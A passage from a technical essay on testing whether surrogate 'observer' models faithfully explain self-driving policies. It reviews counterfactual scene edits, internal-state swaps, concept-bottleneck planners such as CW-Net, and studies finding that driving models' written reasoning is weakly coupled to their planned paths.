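Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects to the whole approach of training a second model to explain the first. Her argument goes roughly like this:

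1. An explanation model can't match the black box everywhere. If it did, people could use it instead and wouldn't need the black box.
2. It must therefore be wrong for some inputs. If it agrees with the black box 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and people who don't know when it is wrong can't trust either model.
3. Even a model that makes nearly identical predictions may use completely different features.
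4. A correct explanation can still leave out too much to be useful. A heat map can show where a network is looking without showing what it does with that part of the image.
5. Black boxes are often no more accurate than models that people can read, so there is usually no need for one.

She concludes that high-stakes decisions call for models that are interpretable from the start.

Rudin's example of an explanation that uses different features from the original model is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS's scores, found that this model depended on race, and claimed that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS might depend only on factors such as age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. If so, ProPublica's model would be like observer B, which predicts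 the braking from something that usually accompanies the real cause.

The brake-light example supports her on this point but complicates her claim about percentages. Observer B agrees with the policy in 98% of frames, yet it gives the wrong reason every time it brakes. Observer A agrees in 97%, and all its errors lie between 20 and 22 m, so an engineer who knows that range can still trust A outside it. The share of correct explanations could be much lower or somewhat higher than the share of matching outputs.

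Rudin's claim that black boxes are usually unnecessary has good support in the fields she has worked in, including criminal justice, healthcare and finance. A model with three rules predicts rearrest about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. But those rules use facts such as age and number of past offences, and a camera image doesn't come divided into such facts. For computer vision, she claims only that researchers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy. On average, the simple programs that Kohler and colleagues tested performed worse than neural networks on robot tasks and Atari games, and driving from cameras is probably closer to those tasks than to basic control problems.

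Even if she is right about driving, the engineer's car is already on the road. Switching to an interpretable policy can't explain why that car braked, although it might prevent the next incident.

A partial model can be accurate about a stated question. For example, Observer A correctly shows that between 5 and 60 m, the brake lights of the car ahead make no difference to this policy's braking, although it is wrong about what happens at 21 m. The engineer can test this claim by running the policy with the lights on and off, and A's errors elsewhere don't make the claim false. Chlenski and colleagues similarly advise validating a surrogate at the level of the claim it has to support.

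One case study shows why the question has to be narrow. In it, an open model, Qwen 2.5-14B, predicted which sentence of the passage most influenced GPT-4o. In the one-third of cases where a single sentence gave the strongest support for the answer, Qwen picked the right sentence 82% of the time, compared with 63% for counting shared words. In the remaining cases, it was right only 47% of the time.

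Rudin grants that many explanation methods produce useful summaries of a model's predictions, but would like people to call them "summaries" or "trends" instead of explanations. An engineer who has tested a claim on the policy can reasonably claim more than a summary, because she knows what the policy does when one factor changes, but an engineer with only logs often can't. If the lights and the gap had always changed together in her 1,000 frames, she could not have chosen between an observer that used the lights and one that used the gap, and Rudin would be right that neither should be called an explanation.

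## Tests that separate captured reasons from copied behaviour

To measure counterfactual agreement, the engineer runs the policy and the observer on a scene and on an edited version of it, then compares how their outputs change. Most researchers who edit driving scenes run only the driving model on the edited scenes, but running an observer as well adds very little work.

### Scoring the response to an edit

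For an output such as braking force, the engineer compares the two changes:

error = | [g(x′) − g(x)] − [π(x′) − π(x)] |,

where x is the original scene and x′ the edited one. If removing a shadow cuts the policy's braking from 4 to 0 m/s² and the observer's from 3.5 to 3, the error is 3.5. The observer fitted the original frame well but hardly responded to the edit.

For manoeuvres, she counts how often the action changes. Most edits leave the action alone, so an observer that never reacts to any edit can still have high overall agreement. She should report two figures instead:

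- The response rate is the share of edits that changed the policy's action where the observer switched to the same new action.
- The stability rate is the share of edits that left the policy's action alone where the observer's action also stayed the same.

An observer that never reacts has a response rate of 0% and a stability rate of 100%. A mimic can score low on either rate. For example, if the policy brakes for a short gap but the observer brakes for brake lights, the observer has a low stability rate when a tester edits the lights.

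### Removing road users from recorded scenes

When a policy can only be queried, the simplest edit to its input is to delete something. In *CausalAgents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) deleted road users from scenes in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. These scenes consist of tracked objects and a map, so deleting a car doesn't leave a hole in an image. They tested motion forecasters that predicted the path of the car that recorded the scene. This task is close to planning a path, though a forecaster is not a full driving policy.

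Five people reviewed each 20-second clip and marked every road user that might influence the driver. The researchers counted a road user as causal if any of the five had marked it. On average, 13% of road users met this test. The researchers then deleted all the others, which should not change how a person would drive.

Each forecaster predicts six paths, and its error is the average distance between the recorded path and the closest of the six. Deleting the non-causal road users changed this error by an average of 0.07 to 0.23 m per scene, depending on the model, or 25% to 38% of the original error. The models' average error rose by only about 2% to 8%, because the error fell in many scenes, partly offsetting the increases in others. The engineer should therefore compare the policy and the observer scene by scene.

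| Deleted road users | Average change in error per scene |
|---|---|
| All causal | 0.145 m |
| All non-causal | 0.131 m |
| Non-causal, as many as there were causal ones | 0.051 m |
| All stationary | 0.089 m |

Roelofs and colleagues found that deleting all the irrelevant road users changed the error almost as much as deleting all the relevant ones, largely because many more road users were irrelevant. When they deleted equal numbers of each, deleting the irrelevant ones had about a third of the effect. An engineer who deletes a pedestrian should also delete an unrelated road user as a control.

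Suppose a policy slows down in car parks because of pedestrians, while the observer relies on the number of parked cars. Deleting the parked cars raises the observer's predicted speed but doesn't change the policy's speed. The policy itself may also rely on irrelevant details. Roelofs and colleagues suspect that some forecasters had learned to use details such as the number of cars in a distant car park, and a faithful observer of such a model has to react to those cars too. Human labels are therefore useful for choosing edits, but the observer has to be judged against the policy's own response.

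Deleting a car can change the model's output even if the model was not treating that car as an obstacle. After some deletions, the forecasters predicted paths that broke the rules of the road, which suggests they had used other vehicles to infer where driving was allowed, even though they had a map. The output may also change because a nearly empty scene is unfamiliar to the model. If two pedestrians both block the way, deleting only one may leave the output unchanged, so the engineer should also delete road users in pairs.

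The engineer can move objects instead of deleting them, as NVIDIA did with the salient regions in its PilotNet test, which keeps the number of road users the same. To compare paths before and after an edit, Roelofs and colleagues divided the ground into half-metre squares and measured the overlap between the squares each set of paths covered. She could use this measure without a recorded human path, but it ignores speed, so phantom braking would show up only as a somewhat shorter path.

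Deleting road users from training scenes can also do harm if the engineer does it carelessly. When Roelofs and colleagues randomly dropped stationary road users from one forecaster's training scenes, the forecaster became less sensitive (an average change of 0.183 m, down from 0.226 m), which is an improvement for a forecaster. But if the engineer deletes cars from the observer's training scenes and keeps the policy's original outputs as the correct answers, the observer learns to ignore those cars whether or not the policy does. To avoid this, she has to rerun the policy on every edited scene.

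### Editing camera images

Deleting a car from a camera image means filling in the road behind it. An engineer can render the scene again in a simulator, but she needs a generative model to alter a recorded frame realistically. *STEEX* (Jacob, Zablocki and colleagues, 2022) uses one to look for small changes that would alter a model's decision. The user can restrict these changes to chosen regions, such as the road. Because the method preserves the layout of the scene, it cannot test whether the position of a car matters.

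Zemni, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *OCTET*, removed this restriction. Their generative model describes a street scene as up to 40 "blobs", each with a position, a size, a shape and a list of numbers for its appearance. During training, many blobs come to correspond to objects such as the car ahead, without anyone labelling them. To find an edit, the method searches for the blob description z that minimises

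L_decision(M(G(z)), y) + λ L_dist(z, z_q),

where G turns the description into an image, M is the model under study, y is the decision the user wants to see, and z_q describes the original frame. The first part of the sum pushes M towards the new decision, while the other part keeps the number of altered blobs small.

The researchers applied this search to classifiers that predict whether a car can move forward, stop, turn left or turn right. In one scene, the car in front seemed to have its brake lights on, but the classifier did not predict "stop". The search showed that it would have done so if that car had been closer and its brake lights clearer, or if another vehicle had shown brake lights. The researchers had not expected the second result.

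The search needs gradients through M, so an engineer who can only query the policy can't run the search on it. She can run it on the observer, whose weights she has, and then submit the edited images to the policy. If reducing the glare makes the observer stop braking but the policy still brakes, the observer has not captured the policy's reason for braking. However, a search on the observer only finds factors that the observer uses. If the observer ignores shadows, the search won't suggest removing one, so she also needs edits chosen independently of the observer.

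Before making an edit, the method has to rebuild the camera frame from blobs. Zemni and colleagues found that the rebuilt image alone changed the classifier's decision in about 9% of cases, so the engineer should compare the edited image with the rebuilt one, not the original frame. The figure would have been 27% if the researchers had not tuned the rebuilt image to preserve the classifier's internal features. An observer may use different features, so the engineer also has to check that the rebuilt image doesn't change either model's output.

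A small edit can also flip a decision without revealing why the policy made it. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, point out that counterfactual explanations are formally equivalent to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a network, often in ways people can't see. Restricting the search to realistic scenes helps, but does not guarantee that the edit reveals the usual cause. OCTET and STEEX can find an edit that flips the decision close to 100% of the time. But moving a truck into the lane would make almost any policy brake, and that doesn't explain why the policy braked when the lane was empty.

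### Searching for the smallest change that flips an action

When a scene consists of a few separate facts, the engineer can search all nearby scenes without gradients. Elashkin and Grumberg (2025), in *STACHE*, do this for reinforcement-learning agents in small grid environments. They measure the distance between two states by adding up the differences in numerical facts, such as coordinates, and counting 1 for each category that differs, such as the destination. The search works outwards from the state they want to explain:

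1. Query the policy on every state that is one step away.
2. If the action is the same, add that state to the "robustness region" and continue the search from there.
3. If the action is different, record the state as a counterfactual and don't search beyond it.
4. When there is nothing left to search, keep the counterfactuals closest to the start.

In one test, a fully trained agent controlling a simulated taxi chose to pick up a passenger in the same square. The robustness region had only three states, which differed only in the destination. Moving the taxi or the passenger by one step changed the action. This makes sense because a pickup depends on their positions, not on the destination. When the same agent was driving south towards a passenger, the region had 125 states. A half-trained agent chose the wrong direction there, and every single-step change altered its action.

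Elashkin and Grumberg avoid surrogates because a surrogate can differ from the policy, so explanations drawn from it may be wrong. They search by querying the policy itself, so every tipping point they find is real. *Counterfactual Explainer Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning Models Using Policy Distillation* (2023) combines counterfactual explanations with distillation, but any tipping point found in a distilled copy still needs to be checked on the original policy.

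This is a good argument for doing without an observer when the problem is small and queries are unlimited, but driving scenes vary too much for an exhaustive search. An engineer can still use the search to test an observer on a simplified scene, by running it on the policy and the observer from the same state and comparing which factor changes each model's decision. If the policy stops braking when the shadow is two steps lighter and the observer does so at three, they share a reason but have different thresholds. An observer that only copies behaviour might keep braking until the glare fades.

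The result of a search for the smallest change to a scene depends on the units used to measure changes. With distance in metres, moving a car by 1 m counts as much as turning a red light green. In centimetres, the same move would count as 100 steps, and the search would return the traffic light as the smallest change. The search also visits states that might never occur on a road, where disagreement between the models may not matter.

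### Rerunning a scene with different traffic

A policy may change lanes because of what it expects a van to do over the next ten seconds, and editing one frame won't reveal that. The engineer can instead rerun the scene in a simulator and change how the van behaves. CEMA, Gyevnar and colleagues' method for explaining motion planners, simulates many alternative versions of events to find the factors that best account for the planner's decision.

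A researcher can test an observer by letting it and the policy drive through the same altered versions of a situation. Suppose the policy changes lanes in 80 of 100 runs behind a slow van and in 20 of 100 when the van drives at normal speed. The observer changes lanes in 75 and 70 of 100 runs. The two behave similarly in the original situation, where the van is slow, but the van's speed changes the policy's rate by 60 percentage points and the observer's by only 5.

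The comparison becomes harder to interpret as each run goes on, because once the observer brakes slightly earlier than the policy, the surrounding traffic reacts and the two models face different situations. As in DAgger, the engineer should therefore also run the policy on the states that the observer reaches. Unrealistic simulated drivers are another risk, because a policy may react to a van that moves in a way no real van would.

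In CEMA's user study, participants rated the explanations and their own trust in the vehicle. These ratings help in designing explanations, but they can't replace interventions, because people can rate a false explanation highly.

### Comparing attributions

If the engineer has the policy's gradients or weights, she can compare the two models without editing anything by computing an attribution map for each, using the same method and baseline image. If the policy's score for the shadow is high and the observer's is near zero, the observer is probably a mimic.

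A match between the two models' attribution maps is much weaker evidence, as in the shadow-and-glare example. If she trained the observer on the same kind of map, she should compare the models with another method, such as removal scores if the training used gradients. Attribution is best used here to choose which edits to try, since it takes little compute.

### Swapping internal states between runs

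With access to the weights, the engineer can also intervene inside the network. Suppose she thinks a certain group of units encodes the distance to the car ahead. She runs the policy on frame A, where that car is far away on a bend, and on frame B, where it is close on a straight road. Then she runs frame A again, but replaces the values of those units with their values from frame B. If the units carry the distance and the policy uses it, the policy should now brake while still steering round the bend.

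This is an interchange intervention. In *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) write the altered network as N with H ← H_s, where H is the group of units and H_s is their value on the source input, here frame B. They contrast it with probing, where researchers train a small model to read a quantity from a network's units. A successful probe shows that the units contain the information, but the network may not use it.

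Geiger and colleagues use such swaps to test for causal abstraction, which means that a simple model describes the causal structure of a more complex one. To test an observer this way, the engineer matches each of its intermediate quantities, such as "gap to the car ahead", with a group of units in the policy. She swaps that quantity in both models, using the same pairs of frames, and compares the outputs. If the observer is a mimic that relies on the brake lights, she may well find units in the policy that encode them, but swapping those units won't affect the policy's braking, while the same swap in the observer will change the observer's output.

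She can get a false match by swapping too much. In a network without connections that skip layers, replacing an entire layer with its values from frame B always produces the output for frame B, whatever the layer encodes. This is why the frames in the example differ in steering as well as distance. If the car also stops steering for the bend, the swapped units encode more than the distance. She can also get a match by luck if she tries hundreds of groups of units, so she should choose a group on some frames and test it on others. A failed match is ambiguous too, because the policy may store the distance in units she didn't try.

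### Training an observer on counterfactuals

Wu and colleagues train the surrogate to reproduce how the black box's output changes when its input is edited. Their causal proxy models explain classifiers that predict a restaurant review's rating from one to five stars. Each edit changes what a review says about one topic: food, service, ambiance or noise.

Like any observer, the proxy P learns to match the black box N on the original text x. It also learns to predict what N would output for an edited text x̃, without seeing x̃. There are two versions:

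- In the input version, P receives the original review and an added marker that stands for a change such as "food becomes negative". Its output should match N(x̃).
- In the hidden-state version, P receives only the original review. The researchers replace the units reserved for food with their values from another review in which the food is bad, and the output should again match N(x̃).

In the hidden-state version, only the swapped units carry information about the change, so training makes the proxy store its information about food in those units. The proxy then has a readable part that the original network may lack.

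The training data came from CEBaB, a collection of 2,299 restaurant reviews that people had rewritten to change one topic at a time, for a total of 15,089 texts. The researchers also tried a cheaper substitute for rewriting, pairing each review with another that matched it on all but one topic.

They measured each method's error as the distance between the predicted and actual change in N's output. For a classifier built on the language model BERT, the best earlier method had an error of 0.74. The input version reduced this to 0.63 with paired reviews and 0.45 with rewritten ones. The hidden-state version also reached 0.45 with rewritten reviews. Adding the rewritten reviews to the training data of an older method, which predicts the rating from the four topics, hardly helped (0.73). The improvement therefore seems to come from training on the black box's responses to edits rather than from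 having more text.

One rival method asked GPT-3 to write the edited review and then ran the black box on it. When GPT-3 was given rewritten reviews as examples, this method usually did only slightly worse than the best proxy. A similar method for driving would generate the edited frame and query the policy directly, which is attractive when the engineer has a good image editor and enough queries.

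The results are weaker evidence for observers of driving policies. Each proxy started with the black box's architecture and weights, so the experiment does not show that a small or differently built observer could learn the same responses. The test edits also covered the same four topics as the training edits, so a proxy could do well on all four and still be wrong about a fifth, such as price. Even within the four, the word "delicious" oddly contributed to the hidden-state version's score for service in one example.

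### Policies with a planted rule

All these tests compare the observer with a policy whose reasons nobody knows. The engineer can also check her whole procedure on a policy that she has built to follow a known rule. If the observer can't recover that rule, the engineer has little reason to trust the same procedure on a real car.

Zemni and colleagues tested explanations on people by planting a flaw in a driving classifier. The classifier judged whether the car could turn right, but they trained it so that cars on the left could also affect its answer. One group of 20 people studied 16 images with the classifier's decisions and OCTET's edited versions of the images, while a control group of 20 saw only the images and decisions. On 12 new images, the first group predicted the classifier's answer correctly 70% of the time, compared with 52.5% for the control group. When asked what they had noticed,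 65% of the first group mentioned the left side, and nobody in the control group did.

In *Explaining vision-based driving models*, a talk on related work, Zablocki (2025) described GIFT, a method that derives general reasons from single edits. GIFT uses a language model to generate possible causes from descriptions of many edits. For the flawed classifier, these included dense traffic in the left lane but also a wet road and a bright dashboard. GIFT then adds or removes each one in images and measures how often the decision changes. Zablocki reported that detection of the flaw rose to 100%, but did not give the number of participants.

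Edited images don't always help people this much. In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) planted biases in models of synthetic images and asked 240 participants to identify them. Participants who just compared various images with the model's predictions did about as well as those given counterfactual explanations, and better than those given concept-based explanations. An observer should therefore have to beat this simple baseline too.

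These studies tested whether people, rather than a trained observer model, could find a planted flaw. None of the driving studies discussed so far tested whether an observer model could. Among the studies of games and simulated tasks, Zhang and colleagues' search-and-rescue experiment comes closest, but they graded the language model's sentences without checking the decision tree itself against the agents' known rules.

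To run the control for phantom braking, the engineer could write a simulated driver that brakes for dark shadows and ignores glare, then train a network to imitate it in a world where shadows and glare usually occur together. The network may learn to brake for glare instead, so she first edits each factor to confirm that it has learned the intended rule. She then trains an observer on the network's ordinary drives and tests it on frames with only a shadow or only glare. She should also train an observer on a second network without the rule, to see whether her procedure identifies shadows as a reason for braking even when they don't affect it.

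Recovering a planted rule would only show that the procedure can recover rules of roughly that kind. A planted rule is probably simpler than what a large network learns by itself, and it may come up more often in the data. The researcher can make the control harder by having the rule apply in one frame out of a hundred, then one in a thousand, until the observer no longer recovers it.

### A protocol for an auditor

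An auditor who can query the policy could combine these tests as follows:

1. Write down the claim before testing it, including the factor, the range of scenes and the size of change that counts. An example is "on dry highways in daylight, with no vehicle within 100 m, removing a shadow from the lane reduces braking by at least 1 m/s²".
2. List several families of edits that bear on the claim, such as removing the shadow, moving it, lightening it and changing the position of the sun. Set aside at least one family, and some entire routes, before training the observer.
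3. Prepare a control for each edit. This could be a rebuilt but otherwise unedited frame, or an edit of the same size to something irrelevant.
4. Run the policy on the original, the control and the edited scene. If the policy has a memory, edit the preceding frames too. If it acts at random, repeat each run and compare probabilities.
5. Freeze the observer and run it on the same scenes. If its inputs are features such as "vehicle ahead", calculate them again from the edited scene.
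6. Report the response rate, the stability rate and the average error for each family separately. Include the same figures for an observer that never reacts and for an observer trained on another policy.
7. Look for disagreements in both directions, by searching for edits that flip the observer and testing them on the policy, and by trying edits on the policy that the observer would not suggest.
8. Repeat the procedure on a policy with a planted rule and on one without it.

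If the auditor also has the weights, she can compare attributions before step 2 to help choose the edits, and run internal swaps after step 7. If she has only logs, she can't complete step 4, and she should report the claim as untested unless the log has frames where the shadow and the glare occurred separately.

The number of edits limits what a perfect score can show. If the observer matches the policy on all 60 independent edits in a test, then at 95% confidence the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as about 5%. With 300 edits, the limit falls to about 1%. Sixty consecutive frames from one drive don't count as 60 independent edits.

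Step 2 sets aside a whole family of edits because an observer can be a mimic on edited scenes too. Suppose the auditor trains it on 500 frames from which an image editor has removed the shadow. The editor leaves the road slightly too smooth, and the observer learns not to brake when the road looks smooth. It will pass a test on 100 new frames from the same editor, but it will probably fail when she moves the shadow to the next lane or renders the scene in a simulator without one, because the road texture no longer predicts whether the policy brakes. If she then adds those failures to the training data, she needs another family of edits for the next test.

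## Explanations produced inside the driving model

An observer is separate from the policy it explains, so someone always has to check that the two agree. The main alternative is to make the explanation part of the calculation that produces the action. Some researchers force a planner to choose its path using named concepts, and others train a driving model to write out its reasoning before it plans.

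### Planning through named concepts

Eoin Kenny and colleagues at MIT and the self-driving company Motional published the Concept-Wrapper Network, or CW-Net, in *Nature*, in 2026. They began with a planner that had learned from human driving by inverse reinforcement learning, a method that infers what reward the drivers seem to be pursuing. The planner's last layer turned the network's internal features into that reward. To make CW-Net, the researchers:

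1. removed the reward layer and left the rest of the network as it was;
2. put a concept classifier in its place, which converts the features into scores for situations such as "close to cyclist" or "approaching stopped vehicle";
3. added a new reward layer that receives only those scores;
4. trained the classifier and the new layer together, so that the scores match labelled concepts and the driving decisions match those of an ordinary planner.

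The new planner computes r(c(h(x))) for an input x, where h is the unchanged part of the network, c is the classifier and r is the new reward layer. The scene can affect the reward only by changing a concept score, which is why Kenny calls the explanations "causally faithful". In Kim and colleagues' 2018 model, by contrast, a separate network generated the explanatory sentences, and the driving did not depend on them.

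In *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, Motional's account of the published work, Tomov (2026) goes a little further and says that if the car brakes, a concept triggered the braking. This is true only when the planner commands the braking, and in one of the road tests described below, a backup system stopped the car.

### Why the result is a different planner

To build a CW-Net, an investigator needs the planner's weights, the right to replace and retrain part of the planner, and labelled data. Logs or unrestricted queries alone are not enough. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the training set contained 130 million example scenes, each labelled with several concepts.

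CW-Net leaves the layers below the replaced one unchanged but gives the planner a new final stage, and its concept scores explain the new planner's decisions. The same article's claim that CW-Net produces explanations without altering the original deep learning model is therefore true only of those lower layers.

If a manufacturer installs CW-Net after a phantom braking incident, CW-Net is an observer with respect to that incident, because the old planner did the braking. It has a big advantage over an outside observer because it shares all but the last layer with the planner it copies. But its new reward layer could weigh the shared features differently. For example, if the features represent shadow and glare separately, the old layer might have relied on the shadow and the new one on the glare. An engineer would have to run both planners on the same edited scenes to check for such a difference.

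Tomov reports that CW-Net's driving capability differed by less than 1% from that of leading driving algorithms in benchmarks. This is reassuring for someone who wants to deploy the new planner, but it is weak evidence that the old and new planners brake in the same frames.

### Tests on a real car and with online participants

The researchers put CW-Net in a Motional vehicle with an experienced safety operator in the driver's seat. They used an earlier, experimental planner with known gaps. In one test, the car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone, so the operator assumed the cone was the cause, but the car still stopped after the researchers removed it. Tomov says CW-Net's display showed that the planner was "hallucinating" a stopped vehicle ahead.

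Removing the cone was an intervention, and it would have ruled out the operator's explanation without any display. The concept score showed that the planner was acting as if a vehicle had stopped in its path, but not what in the scene raised the score. Similarly, the engineer with the braking car would learn that the planner had registered a stopped vehicle, but would still have to find out whether the shadow or the glare was responsible. The score would help her do this because an edit could lower it from 0.9 to 0.7 without changing the braking, an effect she would miss if she had only the planner's output.

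In another test, emergency braking repeatedly stopped the car for a cyclist. The operator assumed that the planner was responding to the cyclist, but it had chosen a path that would have caused a collision. MIT News says the model was not properly configured to detect the cyclist, whereas Tomov says the vehicle detected the cyclist but the planner did not use this in its decisions. The operator became more cautious around the cyclist, and later analysis showed that this caution was justified.

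An engineer with a separate record of the planner's output would have seen the dangerous path without needing any concepts. A live display is useful because the operator could not inspect such a record while driving.

The researchers also ran online simulation studies using situations recorded on roads in Las Vegas. MIT News reports that the explanations significantly improved participants' ability to predict what the vehicle would do, but does not say by how much. Testing people's predictions is better than asking whether they find an explanation convincing. The most informative comparison would be with a group shown incorrect concepts, since people in Pruthi and colleagues' language study did no worse with randomly marked words than with real attributions. The gains may be smaller for a planner with fewer unusual behaviors to discover.

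The Rundown AI's newsletter article *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* cites caveats from the project's website. The website describes CW-Net as a proof of concept, tested in a limited set of scenarios on one type of planner. Drivers also needed time to interpret the displayed probabilities, which could be a problem when they have a second or two to intervene.

### What a concept score can carry besides its name

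The Rundown AI also reports concept classification errors in the paper's supplementary results. An explanation can still be faithful despite such an error. If the classifier wrongly detects a stopped vehicle and the planner brakes because of that score, the display shows the real cause of the braking, even though there is no stopped vehicle.

A score that carries information its name doesn't convey is a worse problem. Suppose the reward for holding speed is 3 − 100c, where c is the score for "close to cyclist", and the reward for braking is always 0. On an open road with no cyclist, c is 0.01, so holding speed earns 2 and the car continues. When a shadow crosses the lane, still with no cyclist present, c rises to 0.05, so holding speed earns −2 and the car brakes. The display shows 1% and then 5%, and a driver would read both as "no cyclist". The score's name therefore doesn't explain why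 the car braked, even though the planner's decision depended only on that score.

Training the classifier and the reward layer together makes this possible. Moving c from 0.01 to 0.05 increases the classifier's cross-entropy loss by only about 0.04, and the reward layer may gain more than that from the difference. L2X, the pixel-selection method that hid a digit's identity in a pixel's position, learned its code through the same kind of joint training.

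A label such as "close to cyclist" is coarse, but a planner has to distinguish between paths that differ by less than a metre. If a planner that chooses through such labels drives almost as well as it did without them, the finer information must still reach its choice, possibly through small differences between the labels' scores. There is no evidence that CW-Net passes information this way, but its driving score is a reason to check.

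An engineer with access to the planner could round every concept score to 0 or 1 and run the car again. If it drives much worse, the planner was relying on the exact scores. That wouldn't prove that the scores contained hidden information, because 0.6 and 0.9 can reflect real differences in certainty. The engineer could then compare scenes that have no cyclist and where the cyclist score c is below 0.1. If the planner's choices still depend on c, the score carries information about something other than whether a cyclist is present. The engineer could also set c to 0.9 on an empty road and check whether the car behaves as it does near a real cyclist.

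### Models that write their reasons first

Vision-language-action models take camera images and text as input and output text and a planned path. Many write their reasoning first, for example that a pedestrian is entering the crosswalk and the car should slow down. Because this text comes before the path, it can influence it. But the part of the model that plans the path, unlike CW-Net's reward layer, usually also has access to the images and the car's recent motion, so it doesn't have to use the text.

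Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, tested whether it does. They built a dataset of about 50,000 driving situations from nuPlan, each with an explanation written by GPT-4.1, and trained versions of the open model Qwen2.5-VL with different inputs removed. The "car data" in the table is the car's current motion, past positions and navigation goal, supplied as text. The scores are for the first three seconds of the plan, and higher is better.

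| What the model used | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| Images, car data and written reasoning | 92.56 | 92.38 |
| Images and car data | 92.58 | 92.60 |
| Car data only | 92.92 | 92.54 |
| Images, reasoning and car data without past positions | 82.82 | 87.93 |
| Images, reasoning and navigation goal | 57.70 | 81.32 |
| Images and reasoning | 54.56 | 79.19 |

Leaving out the reasoning made almost no difference, while leaving out the car data made the results much worse. A second model, LLaVA-1.6, gave similar results. Reasoning didn't clearly reduce collisions either. With Qwen, the version with reasoning collided slightly less often than the version with images but no reasoning (2.15% against 2.55%). With LLaVA, the version with images and reasoning collided more often than the one with neither (3.05% against 2.09%).

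The model in the third row of the table scores over 92 without seeing the road, so the test contains few situations where a car has to respond to something new within three seconds. Because the images hardly matter on this test, reasoning about them has little chance to improve the score, which limits what the other rows can show.

The training text is another reason to expect a weak link between the explanation and the predicted path. Song and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the scene and the path the human driver then took, and asked it to explain that path. The driving model therefore learned to write plausible justifications of human driving and, as a separate task, to predict a path, which it could do by extending the car's recent motion.

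### Changing the text or the car's history

Comparing separately trained models can't show whether a particular model uses its own text. Song and colleagues therefore took the model with reasoning, replaced the decision in its text with an incompatible one from another scene, and let it continue to the path. Its open-loop score fell from 92.56 to 92.39 and its closed-loop score from 92.38 to 92.17. Replacing the images with contradictory ones had equally little effect. These average scores could miss changes in individual paths, for example where a slower and a faster path are both acceptable.

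Their most direct evidence comes from changing the car's history. They mirrored the sideways part of its past movement, so that a car that had been moving left seemed to have been moving right, without changing the images. The planned manoeuvre switched direction. In every output they inspected by hand from one model, the text still gave reasons for the original direction, so the model could justify a left turn and then plan a right turn. An engineer who read only the text would have been wrong about which way the car planned to go.

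A related test added a false sideways speed to the car data. For a car travelling at 10 m/s, a 10% offset means 1 m/s sideways, which would move the end of the path by 3 m over three seconds if the model treated the number as accurate. With a 10% offset, the end of the path moved 5.89 m on average, 2.17 times as far as the offset implied. GPT-4o, which had no extra training for driving, moved it by 2.55 m, or 1.35 times the implied distance.

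Song and colleagues interpret this as reliance on a shortcut, because a model that understood the scene should use the images to correct the error. That standard is demanding, since a still image shows where a car is but not how fast it is moving sideways, so it can be reasonable to rely on the speed reading. However, the path moved further than the false reading implied, which is harder to defend.

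The researchers also measured attention in the last layer as the model planned the path. It gave 27% of its attention to the car data, 19% to its own reasoning and under 2% to the images. They conclude that reasoning and planning are almost entirely disconnected. The interventions support that conclusion better than the attention figures do, because 19% is not a small share and attention is a poor guide to influence.

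### Measuring the distance between paths

*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) tested four existing models, AutoVLA, Alpamayo-R1, Alpamayo-1.5 and ORION. It compared each model's new path with the path the model had planned from its own unedited text. This comparison avoids the problem with average scores.

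Some edits deleted the text or replaced it with meaningless filler. Others changed the decision, for example from stopping for a pedestrian to continuing because the way ahead was clear, or inserted a decision from another scene. Any change of wording can disturb a model slightly, so the researchers also paraphrased each text without changing its meaning. They then subtracted the effect of the paraphrase:

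effect of meaning = (distance moved after the edit) − (distance moved after the paraphrase).

If a reversed decision moves the path by 0.5 m and a paraphrase moves it by 0.4 m, only 0.1 m is due to the change in meaning. Someone testing an observer could use the same paraphrase control for any edit that involves text.

Across models and benchmarks, changing the meaning of the stated reasoning had a small effect compared with blacking out the cameras. Manalu and colleagues conclude that the reasoning is weakly coupled to the driving. However, blacking out every camera is an extreme comparison, and a much smaller effect could still matter on the road. For example, a shift of half a metre is small next to one of ten metres, but it could take a car out of its lane.

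The effect of editing a model's explanation also depends on the model's design. AutoVLA generates its path from a context that includes the finished text, so an edit directly changes the planner's input. ORION's planner receives an internal summary instead of the text. If editing ORION's text has no effect on the path, the text can't be what steers the car, but it could still resemble the summary's contents.

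A model may also be right to ignore false text. If the cameras show a pedestrian and someone changes the text to "the road is clear", the car should still stop. The image and the text are then substitutes, like the shadow and glare in the earlier example.

Testing this requires hiding the images as well as changing the text. *CausalDriveBench* reports a small experiment that gave models contradictory reasoning while masking different inputs. Alpamayo-1.5's path did not change under any combination. OpenREAD's path stayed the same whenever it had the images, which suggests that the text may have had some influence when the images were masked. The experiment covered only one scene, so it can show that ignoring the text is possible, but not how often it happens.

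### Removing the object that the text names

Editing the text tests whether the text affects the path, but testing whether the object named in the text affects the path requires editing the scene. Manalu and colleagues found scenes where a model's text named a single removable object as the reason for its action, erased that object from all the camera views, and ran the model again. They edited scenes for 157 objects named by Alpamayo-1.5, 164 by Alpamayo-R1 and 104 by AutoVLA.

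Five people rated three candidate image editors on realism and on how completely they removed the object. The best scored 4.61 out of 5, partly because it also erased the object's shadows, reflections and glare. This helps when the object is a car, because a model could otherwise still detect it from its shadow. It would be a drawback in studying phantom braking, because removing a vehicle and its shadow together cannot show which of them caused the braking.

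The result of this test has two parts, because both the text and the path may change.

| After removing the named object | Path changes | Path stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Text changes | The object affects both. The text may or may not affect the path. | The text follows the scene, but the object did not determine the path. |
| Text stays the same | The object affects the path, but the text does not reflect its removal. | Neither depends on the object, or something else in the scene can replace it. |

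Even the top-left result does not show that the path depends on the text, because a pedestrian can separately cause the model to write "pedestrian" and to plan to slow down. The result is enough for an engineer who only wants to know whether the pedestrian mattered, but if she wants to steer the car by correcting its text, she also needs to know that changing the text changes the path.

### Answers about causes and planned paths

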